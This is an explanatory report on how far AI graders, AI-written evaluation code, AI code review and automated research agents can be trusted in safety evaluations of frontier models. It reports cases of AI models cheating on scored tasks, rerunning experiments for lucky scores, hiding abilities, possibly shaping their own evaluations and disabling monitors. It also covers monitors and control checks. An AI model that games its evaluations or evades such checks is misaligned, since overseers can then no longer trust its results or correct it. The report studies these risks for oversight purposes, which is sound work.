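Missed cases are harder to check. If someone reads 200 of the 1,920 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing, the rest could still include about 29 harmful ones by the rule of three. Transcripts from models with deliberately added bad behaviour can help, because the team knows which ones the grader should flag. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has also built MALT, a collection of manually reviewed examples of behaviour that undermines evaluations, such as a model exploiting flaws in the scoring or hiding its abilities.

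At a larger scale, it is impractical for people to read every flag. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. The system's reliability therefore depends mostly on the second automated review, which selects about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts for a person to see.

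Comparisons between models are more robust than absolute rates, but only if the grader is equally accurate on both models. In that case, its errors shrink the difference between their flagged rates but don't reverse it. With the figures above, a true gap of 2 points would appear as about 1.6 points. Anthropic likewise advises Petri's users to rely on relative scores.

### Do graders favour their own relatives?

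Petri's first trial provides some evidence that AI judges can favour models from their own developer. Anthropic used five models as judges and compared their average scores for each model tested. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. Anthropic calls this evidence of bias slight. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was lenient towards all the models, and Anthropic advises against using it as the only judge.

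A pattern like GPT-5's may arise because the judge favours a familiar style, or because it applies the same standard of acceptable behaviour as the other model and therefore finds no fault. Rewriting transcripts in a neutral style could reduce the first problem but wouldn't affect the second.

Leniency can also be mistaken for favouritism. *Verification Mirage* and *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, both from 2026, tried to rule out this confusion. To establish self-preference in safety grading, a study would need to hold the behaviour in the transcripts constant and change only the model that produced them. The Petri comparison didn't do this, so it gives reason for caution but doesn't measure bias.

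A model may also favour itself when choosing between options, such as which company's AI to recommend. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test four Claude models for this bias and got the same ranking as Anthropic's earlier tests, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it had more time to reason, mainly because it more often pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. This is encouraging, but a grader in an automated evaluation usually can't decline, and often isn't told whose transcript it is reading.

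To limit the effect of a judge favouring related models, Petri now usually uses several judges from different developers. Version 2.0 averaged scores from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. If one of the three judges scores a related model's misbehaviour a point too low, the average falls by only a third of a point. Averaging does less to correct mistakes that all three judges share, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

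Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results in that trial, but their developers had also supplied two of the three judges and both auditors. The two models may well have been the safest, and Anthropic had found similar improvements over earlier models from the same companies. Still, a sceptical reader would want to see the scores from Gemini alone, since it was the only judge from another developer. Moving Petri to Meridian Labs doesn't remove this concern, because whoever runs the tests still has to choose a judge, and the most capable judges come from the companies whose models are being tested.

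### Tests written by people contain errors too

Human-made tests are an imperfect standard, even when engineers have checked them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 software problems that human engineers had checked. OpenAI audited 138 of them, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and the other 362 were not audited. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

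Flawed tests make a model look less capable than it is, while seeing the problems in advance makes it look more capable. Underestimating capability is the more dangerous error when evaluating whether a model can do harm. Tests can also be too easy to pass. METR reported in March 2026 that many AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench would not be good enough to merge into the software.

Mathematics has clearer right answers, but problems written by experts still need a second check. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, expert-written problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch's notice of a corrected version, addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems.

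These audits suggest that if a team finds faults in 5% of its AI-written scenarios, it should compare that figure with the fault rate of human-written tests of similar difficulty, not with zero. They don't show that AI-written tests are better than human-written ones. Fixed benchmarks have one advantage, which is that outsiders can examine the same 500 problems for years. Bloom writes new scenarios on each run unless the user tells it not to, so its developers ask people to publish the full settings with any result.

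Even when the tests are sound, the result can depend heavily on a scoring decision. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated.

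The change is so large partly because of how the method works. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Results on long tasks strongly affect that crossing point. If cheating on them counts as success, the curve may barely drop over the task lengths tested, which puts the crossing point far beyond the longest task. METR doesn't consider the figures robust, and had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

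Neither treatment is obviously right, because a model that cheats hasn't shown whether it can do the task. An AI grader that spots cheating well would help sort the runs, but someone would still have to decide how to count them. When the choice matters this much, readers learn more from seeing both figures than from seeing only the preferred one.

### When a model helps to test itself

The last step is to turn results into a safety claim, a statement that a system is safe enough for some use or lacks some dangerous capability. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the company's process. Specialist teams test the model and write a report. A separate team criticises the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive make the decision. Anthropic also consults outside experts on the final results.

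In the same document, Anthropic admitted that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such an opportunity to influence how its own capabilities were measured. It also warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

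Anthropic considered the risk not significant this time because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also said it was monitoring the risk and developing safeguards, but did not describe the safeguards.

The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence about the model's goals presumably came from evaluations that depend on the same software. It still carries some weight because Anthropic also studied the model's internal workings and its behaviour in trial use. But neither reason rules out an unintentional error. A model might fix a test that keeps crashing by having the software record every crash as a failed attempt, which would lower the dangerous-capability score. One simple precaution would be to run an older model with known scores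 through the repaired software and check whether its scores change.

A main claim of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 is that the model could not have undermined the assessment of its alignment, partly because it is unreliable at complex tasks. In an outside review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting claims weaker than the conclusion and suspected that similar bad behaviours might remain undetected. METR recommended examining evaluation awareness and reasoning that hides a model's intentions more closely.

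Automated tests could also no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, because the model had reached most of the scores below which the company could easily rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought sufficiently powerful tools would change the answer. Even if they had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with nearly a fifth of all staff thinking the model could do the job.

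Putting people back in charge of a judgment doesn't by itself make it reliable. METR was also unconvinced by a staff survey in Anthropic's broader Risk Report of the same month, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the argument leaves out a possible middle stage, in which AI greatly speeds up research before it can do all of it.

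### Claude's rating of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and Mint reports that no work had reached AL5.

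Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and notes that its own models made the ratings, so a Claude model judged how much credit Claude deserved. It might give too much credit, perhaps because work records written by an AI agent describe the agent's contribution more fully than the employee's, or too little if much of the AI's work never appears in Slack. Changes over time are somewhat easier to trust than the 26% itself, but only if Anthropic kept the same rating model and staff didn't change how they record their work.

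If people who hadn't seen Claude's ratings rated a few hundred randomly chosen tasks by hand, they would find much of this error. Anthropic's stated safeguards are broader. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company thinks other developers could reproduce the index with third-party validation. Anthropic also plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access to its systems and data comparable to what employees get, according to *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary).

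NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes a separate project in which Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees. METR estimated in a November report that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was responsible for much of the change. Because the estimate concerns the speed of progress, it doesn't directly test the 26% figure, but it supports the broader claim that AI is contributing a lot.

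Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate either. Anthropic removed details from the published report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but removing them leaves the public relying on METR's judgment and the data Anthropic chose to share. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research as a whole depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

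## Who checks AI-written code and AI reviews behind safety claims?

A published result can be wrong even when a grader scores every transcript correctly, because the code that trains the model, records what it does or turns the scores into a percentage can contain errors. AI writes a growing share of that code, and developers increasingly have AI review it too.

### How a fault can change a result unnoticed

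A fault in the training code can lead a team to test the wrong model. For example, a team might train a model not to deceive users, save it in one folder and then accidentally load an older version from another. Every test would run normally, but on a model that never had the training.

A logging fault can hide a model's misbehavior from even a perfect grader. If the software cuts off long records at a fixed length, and a model works normally for most of a task but disables a monitor near the end, the saved transcript may stop before the model does so.

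Analysis code can also lose cases. Suppose a model sabotages 60 of 1,000 runs, or 6%. The grader's answers for 100 runs are in the wrong format, and the script skips those runs. If long, unusual transcripts cause most of the formatting errors, the skipped runs might include 40 of the 60 cases of sabotage. The script would then report 20 cases in 900 runs, or 2.2%.

None of these faults would make the program crash. Kong and colleagues warn that AI-generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. A surprising result might prompt someone to look for a fault, but 2.2% may be about what the team hoped to see. Deliberate flaws are generally harder to find than honest mistakes because whoever adds them has a reason to hide them.

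### What Anthropic reports about its own code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that figure is from May 2026, and the share was in the low single digits when the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

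The 80% is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't show how much of the code a person read. It covers the whole production codebase, so the share could be higher or lower for the code that runs safety evaluations. Claude does work on evaluation code, though. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own tests.

Many Anthropic staff, though not all, believe that Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Even if it is as good, more code would need more checking, because eight times as much code with the same number of faults per line would contain eight times as many faults.

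Anthropic has responded partly by automating review. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an AI reviewer, also Claude, now examines every proposed change, and that some people see human review as a growing bottleneck. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

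That result is useful because those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time. But the tool would have missed about two-thirds of them, and the test covered only bugs that had caused a visible incident. A script that reports 2.2% instead of 6% doesn't cause an outage, so this kind of test can't measure how often the tool would catch such an error.

### What happens to human review when output doubles

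*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence on human review. It covers 802 developers at an ordinary, mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it.

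By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total had roughly tripled because it also had more developers, while the number of people reviewing had grown by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the way the company reviewed them changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
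|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew faster than their share, because the total also rose. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. If the percentages describe the same two periods, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

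The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, also fell slightly. Reverts should have become more common if reviewers had begun to approve much worse code, so this is some evidence that quality held up, but it doesn't prove that review stayed as good as before.

A revert happens only when someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Reverts can also fall as a share of pull requests while their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. The merge rate is even less informative, because it depends on reviewers' standards, which may have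 loosened.

He and colleagues therefore claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also found signs that people took AI-written code seriously. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The decline in human review seems to reflect a shortage of reviewers across the company rather than neglect of AI-written code in particular.

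Public AI research code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the study, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI-written code. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the remaining pull requests, but the rate for those with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

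Review was rarest among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", whose work shows stronger signs of automation. Their review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so some of them may have been skipping review long before they had agents.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. They also say AI reviewers help them understand changes and decide where to look first. StrongDM, a company the paper mentions, instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

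These studies may understate the problem for safety research. The company that He and colleagues studied sells a customer-support platform, and its customers will complain if the platform breaks. Perhaps no one outside a safety team will ever run the team's analysis script, so a fault in it could last much longer.

### Is passing the tests enough?

Automated tests can check more code than people can read, but code that passes them may still not be good enough to use. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

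The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent they were. For example, if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50% (34 ÷ 68). Even after the adjustment, about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

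Some of the rejected solutions broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the original problem, and such faults could change a safety result. Others were only untidy, which matters less at first but makes the next reviewer's work harder.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a developer would normally get feedback and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

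On the other hand, the benchmark's problems are small. The human-written solutions in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, while the software for a safety evaluation can have thousands of lines. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 larger tasks, whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because it lacked adequate tests or was poorly written.

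### When agents run the whole study

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do the parts of a research project beyond writing working code. The agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was trained on. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

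The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nearly all the collaborators the team surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on an error they couldn't resolve, and most were surprised by the result.

The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. In the study of data tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The human reviewer called this a "huge leap".

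In one case, an experiment on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. The agent was right to check, but it would have had less reason to do so if the error had supported the finding.

The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them, so it can't show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems, so they weren't unique to Claude.

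### Why agents did better on known safety problems

A study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme had a much better outcome with the same model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained the small model for about 30 minutes at a time and tried to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks.

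The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and then takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark.

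The leading method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on larger models. In Petri audits of one, three and five turns, they scored better than the untrained model for almost every behaviour and length.

| | Two open research questions | Ten known kinds of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | The question, the budget and a standard: a publishable paper | The behaviours, the benchmarks, the scoring rule and limits on training |
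| What people checked | All the code the agents saved, and the final papers | About 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark |
| What AI checked | Drafts of the paper, but the agent could disregard the advice | The code for every method, with the power to block it |
| Human help along the way | A software repair, a 24-hour extension and a request for clearer writing | None needed to score a method |
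| How success was measured | The original authors' judgment | Benchmark scores, a hidden benchmark and AI-run audits |
| Result | Both papers rejected | Improvement on all ten |

The main difference is that in Chen and colleagues' study, people had already turned the safety problems into scores that the agents could try to improve. Testing an idea took only about 30 minutes of training, so an agent could abandon a bad one without losing much time, and Chen and colleagues could report the best of roughly 150 methods. The agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and each had to commit to a single paper. They also faced a higher standard, because satisfying an expert reviewer is harder than beating an untrained model.

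Chen and colleagues also report that their agents' methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But those researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and picking the best of 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result. Chen's team doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

The check for side effects was also fairly weak. A method failed only if the model's score on a general ability test clearly fell, which required a drop of about 11 to 13 points at these sample sizes. All ten reported methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but can't show that ability is unchanged.

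The 1,601 proposed methods were too many to realistically rerun. Claude Opus 4.8 approved the code before each run, and a second monitor compared the code with the agent's written description. Another monitor later searched the records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 confirmed 39 cases (2.4%). In most of them, the agent ran the same model again hoping for a lucky score. None of the 39 cases produced a method that the team reported.

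The 2.4% excludes any cheating that the monitors missed. Opus 4.8 also proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so one blind spot could have affected all three steps. The hidden benchmark offers some protection, because the operating system stopped the agents from reading it and people had inspected examples from it.

In another experiment, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because Sonnet 5 was training it to score higher on that same audit, the result is weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere.

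*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this kind of success won't extend to all safety research. Some important tasks have no clear measure of success and are hard for people to supervise. On such tasks, AI could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers could become confident in an unsafe model even if no AI had tried to deceive them. The paper doesn't document a case where this happened, but the two rejected papers show why the concern is reasonable. The agents were open about their methods and still drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support.

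Deciding whether a model is safe to release involves both kinds of task. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study are suited to reducing a known behaviour on a good benchmark. Someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks cover the dangers that matter, and the agents can't improve a score for a problem nobody has thought to measure.

### Can AI review the safety report itself?

Developers could also have AI review the document that makes the safety claim, such as a system card, a risk report or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting). None of the studies above tested AI on such documents, but some of their AI reviewers did similar work.

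Checking a report against its records is probably the safer use of AI. The monitor that compared each method's description with its code blocked the method if the two differed materially or the description left out something important. An AI could likewise check whether the number of test runs reported in a system card matches the logs. Outsiders who see only the published report would gain much less from such checks, since the AI auditor in the DiscoveryAgent tests did far worse without the saved records.

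Judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion is harder. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents consulted AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, including that a general conclusion had been drawn from a few failed signals. But the reviewers listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents usually added caveats and narrowed their claims without rethinking the research. A team preparing a risk report could do the same and end up with a more cautious document based on the same weak experiment.

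The choice of reviewer matters too. One AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight in their final reports. A developer under pressure to release a model would have a similar incentive to favour the most lenient reviewer.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the human experts rejected the papers too. This agreement doesn't show that the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing an AI reviewer properly would require sound papers as well as flawed ones.

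Outside reviewers may also use AI. In its February progress report, METR (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as one way to study how much AI speeds up AI research. Gathering evidence this way is different from judging a developer's safety argument. If an outside reviewer relied on Claude to judge a report about Claude that Claude had helped to write, the reviewer and the developer could easily miss the same mistake.

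## Which research rules carry over to AI safety work?

Most rules on AI use in research don't legally bind the people who make safety claims about AI models. They may still be worth following, because a company can adopt a good rule voluntarily and a legislature can make it compulsory. The duties to check outputs and keep records suit safety work well, but rules that depend on the originality of ideas, or on correcting mistakes after publication, are a poor fit.

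### Whom do the rules bind?

Suppose an employee of an AI company has Claude write a test for sabotage and grade the results. She doesn't work for a university and probably has no public grant, so neither a university's policy nor NIH's originality rule applies to her. The US misconduct regulation covers only research that the Public Health Service funds. If she submits the experiment to ICML, she must follow the conference's rules for the paper, but the company can put the same experiment in a system card without following any of them.

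The third version of the European Commission's guidelines addressed researchers and organisations in "the public and private research ecosystems", which would include AI companies. But the guidelines aren't binding, so a company can ignore them without penalty.

A company that wants such rules can adapt existing ones. The University of Oxford lets anyone use and adapt the text of its policy, and the fourth version of the European Commission's guidelines encourages institutions to adapt the guidelines. But a company that puts a rule in its own staff handbook can waive it, for instance when a release is running late. A rule in a contract with an outside evaluator is harder to waive because the evaluator would have to agree.

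### When AI is both the subject and the tool

Oxford's policy excludes "researching GenAI" from its scope, along with training and fine-tuning models. A doctoral student at Oxford might study whether a model sabotages code, using a coding agent to write the test software and a second model to grade 2,000 transcripts. The policy doesn't specify whether the exclusion covers her whole project or only her study of the model.

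The narrower reading makes more sense. She uses the coding agent as a biologist would, and the policy covers that use in other fields. Under the broader reading, a student could have a chatbot write her literature review without declaring it, just because her thesis is about chatbots. A student who relied on the broader reading would still have a reasonable defence if the university investigated.

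The grader is harder to classify. Scoring transcripts is text analysis, which Oxford counts as substantive use. But if her thesis is also about how reliable graders are, the grader is part of what she is studying. The policy doesn't cover fine-tuning a model to spot sabotage, but it seems to cover using that model to score her main results.

Oxford also expects a declaration only for "discrete" AI tools, not for AI functions in existing software. This exemption is sensible for a grammar checker in a word processor. But many programmers now work in editors with AI built in, so the student might have to declare code she copied from a chatbot but not the same code from her editor.

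If she is unsure, she can declare the use in a few sentences. Oxford could also settle this by stating that the exclusion covers AI as a subject of research, not as a tool. The co-chairs of the responsible committee can approve such a clarification without a full committee review.

### What safety organisations and forums have published

METR has published detailed rules on confidentiality, but apparently none on its staff's use of AI. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which staff mark on documents and Slack channels. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate and see its outputs. If the model isn't public, everyone at METR refers to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

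Confidentiality can conflict with the advice to use a grader from a different developer. If METR gave an unreleased OpenAI model's transcripts to Claude, it could be disclosing OpenAI's confidential material to Anthropic. METR could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, though open models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones.

METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses free tokens from them for evaluations, research and engineering. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens. The developer of a model may therefore also supply the AI that METR uses to study it. This is a good reason to tell readers which model did which part of the work, though it doesn't show that METR's results are biased.

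Online forums have more explicit rules on AI use. LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post their work, adopted a policy in early 2026 that requires authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block. The site also automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector. The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes, and authors may be unable to defend sentences they didn't write. An older LessWrong policy page also bars first-time writers from submitting any AI text.

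The policy exempts code, and it exempts facts and arguments that someone developed with AI but wrote up in their own words. The boundary isn't obvious even for prose. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, dictates drafts, has Google's Gemini tidy them and edits the result. He worried that he would have to label several of his widely read posts as AI output, but the moderators told him the posts were fine.

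The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, first asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves. Some disclosed uses that didn't need disclosing, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed they had substantially edited it. Since 3 July 2026, the forum has used a detector to label posts automatically, on a scale from no label to "~Entirely AI Written". It also recommends, but doesn't require, that users check statistics an AI found before repeating them.

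Both forums' labels are about who wrote the prose. A post about a safety evaluation needs no label if a person wrote the text, even if AI wrote the test software, graded every transcript and drew the graphs, while a post about a careful experiment run entirely by people may get one because a chatbot rewrote it. A commenter on the EA Forum's policy objected that repeating a mistaken AI finding in your own words can be worse than having AI write up research you have checked. Another replied that readers' votes would deal with bad research, and that their own concern was knowing whether they were talking to a person. That concern is reasonable on a discussion site, but voters are unlikely to notice errors such as an analysis script skipping 100 runs.

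Fairless (2026) argues in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* that organisations should adopt strong norms for disclosing AI use in everything they communicate externally. This broader norm might help AI safety organisations, for which the most useful disclosures would be about code and analysis.

### A lab that avoids generative AI by default

The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) is much stricter. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, mainly evaluates AI and its effects on society. In October 2026 it made non-use of generative AI its default, so researchers who want to use generative AI must justify doing so.

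The Lab's researchers should write down why they want to use AI and consider alternatives, such as a non-AI tool or a local expert. The Lab strongly questions using AI to generate hypotheses and ideas or to synthesise findings. It is more open to AI-generated code, as long as the researcher sets the design and the coding isn't itself a way of producing knowledge. It calls higher levels of use "wholly unacceptable", partly because they make it hard to tell what the researcher contributed. It doesn't say exactly where those levels begin.

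Some of the Lab's reasons to avoid generative AI are ethical, including environmental harm, labour exploitation and the concentration of power. These may be good reasons, but they don't affect whether a result is correct. Its scientific reasons bear more directly on safety work. The Lab points out that researchers now routinely use generative AI to classify text and label data, so it is a tool for evaluation as well as the thing being evaluated. The Lab also asks how far anyone can trust findings that depend on models that are no longer available.

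Whether others can check a result depends largely on what the researchers saved. Suppose a team grades 2,000 transcripts with a model that its developer withdraws a year later. Nobody can repeat the grading exactly, but people or another model can grade the same transcripts again. If the team kept only the scores, nobody can check them. Losing the model under test is worse, because nobody can then generate new transcripts from it.

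Writing code involves research decisions, which complicates the Lab's exception for code. For example, if the grader fails to score some transcripts, the analysis script has to skip them, count them as harmful or send them back to the grader. An agent may choose one of these options without the researcher noticing. The exception works better if the researcher writes down these decisions first and then checks that the code follows them.

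A default of not using AI would also be hard to apply at the scale of developers' own tests. Petri's first trial produced 7,770 transcripts, more than anyone is going to read. But developers could adopt the Lab's burden of proof without its default. A team would first have to show, on transcripts labelled by people, that its AI grader was accurate enough for the claim in question.

### How safety work differs from other research

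In AI safety work, the AI tool may be the model under test or a closely related one. When one Claude model grades another, a safety team has reason to expect the grader's errors to favour one answer, because the two models may share a blind spot. A biologist who has Claude analyse protein data has no particular reason to expect this.

Peer review usually takes months, but a developer may finish a safety evaluation days before releasing the model, which leaves less time for review. Much of the evidence is also confidential, because the model is unreleased or the test itself contains dangerous information.

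Finally, correcting a safety test can't undo the effects of a deployment. OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts the day after it published them, and a wrong proof does little damage in a day. A developer that finds a mistake in a safety test can withdraw the model from its own servers, but it can't reverse what people have already done with it. If the developer published the model's weights, it also can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

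These differences affect each duty in its own way.

| Duty | Does it carry over? | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Human contribution | Partly | Drop the originality test but keep the demand for understanding |
| Verification | Yes, with changes | Finish before release, using something independent of the tested model |
| Disclosure | Yes, with changes | Cover code, grading and analysis as well as writing |
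| Records | Yes | Protect them from alteration and let an outsider inspect them |
| Accountability | Not in its usual form | Give a named person the power to delay the release |

### Contribution and verification

NIH assesses originality because it awards grants partly for ideas. System cards aren't grant applications, and a good idea for a safety test is useful wherever it came from. The origin of a test matters mainly when the tested model proposed it, because the model may leave out situations it handles badly. In that case, a person or an unrelated model should add scenarios.

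The requirement that researchers understand their work carries over fully. Even when an AI agent chose the scenario, someone on the team should be able to explain why it would reveal sabotage and what a low score would mean.

Some research rules go further and reserve a whole task for people. The ERC doesn't let its reviewers use AI to assess a proposal's merit, or to summarise it as a substitute for reading it, even on their own computers. A rule like this would prohibit grader models if it applied to every transcript. It makes more sense for the last step, when someone decides whether the evidence supports the safety claim. A manager who reads only an AI summary of the results is in a similar position to a reviewer who reads only an AI summary of a proposal.

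The ERC lets reviewers use a secure local tool to turn their own notes into prose, as long as the tool adds no new judgments. A developer could draft its system cards the same way, with people deciding what the results mean before AI writes them up.

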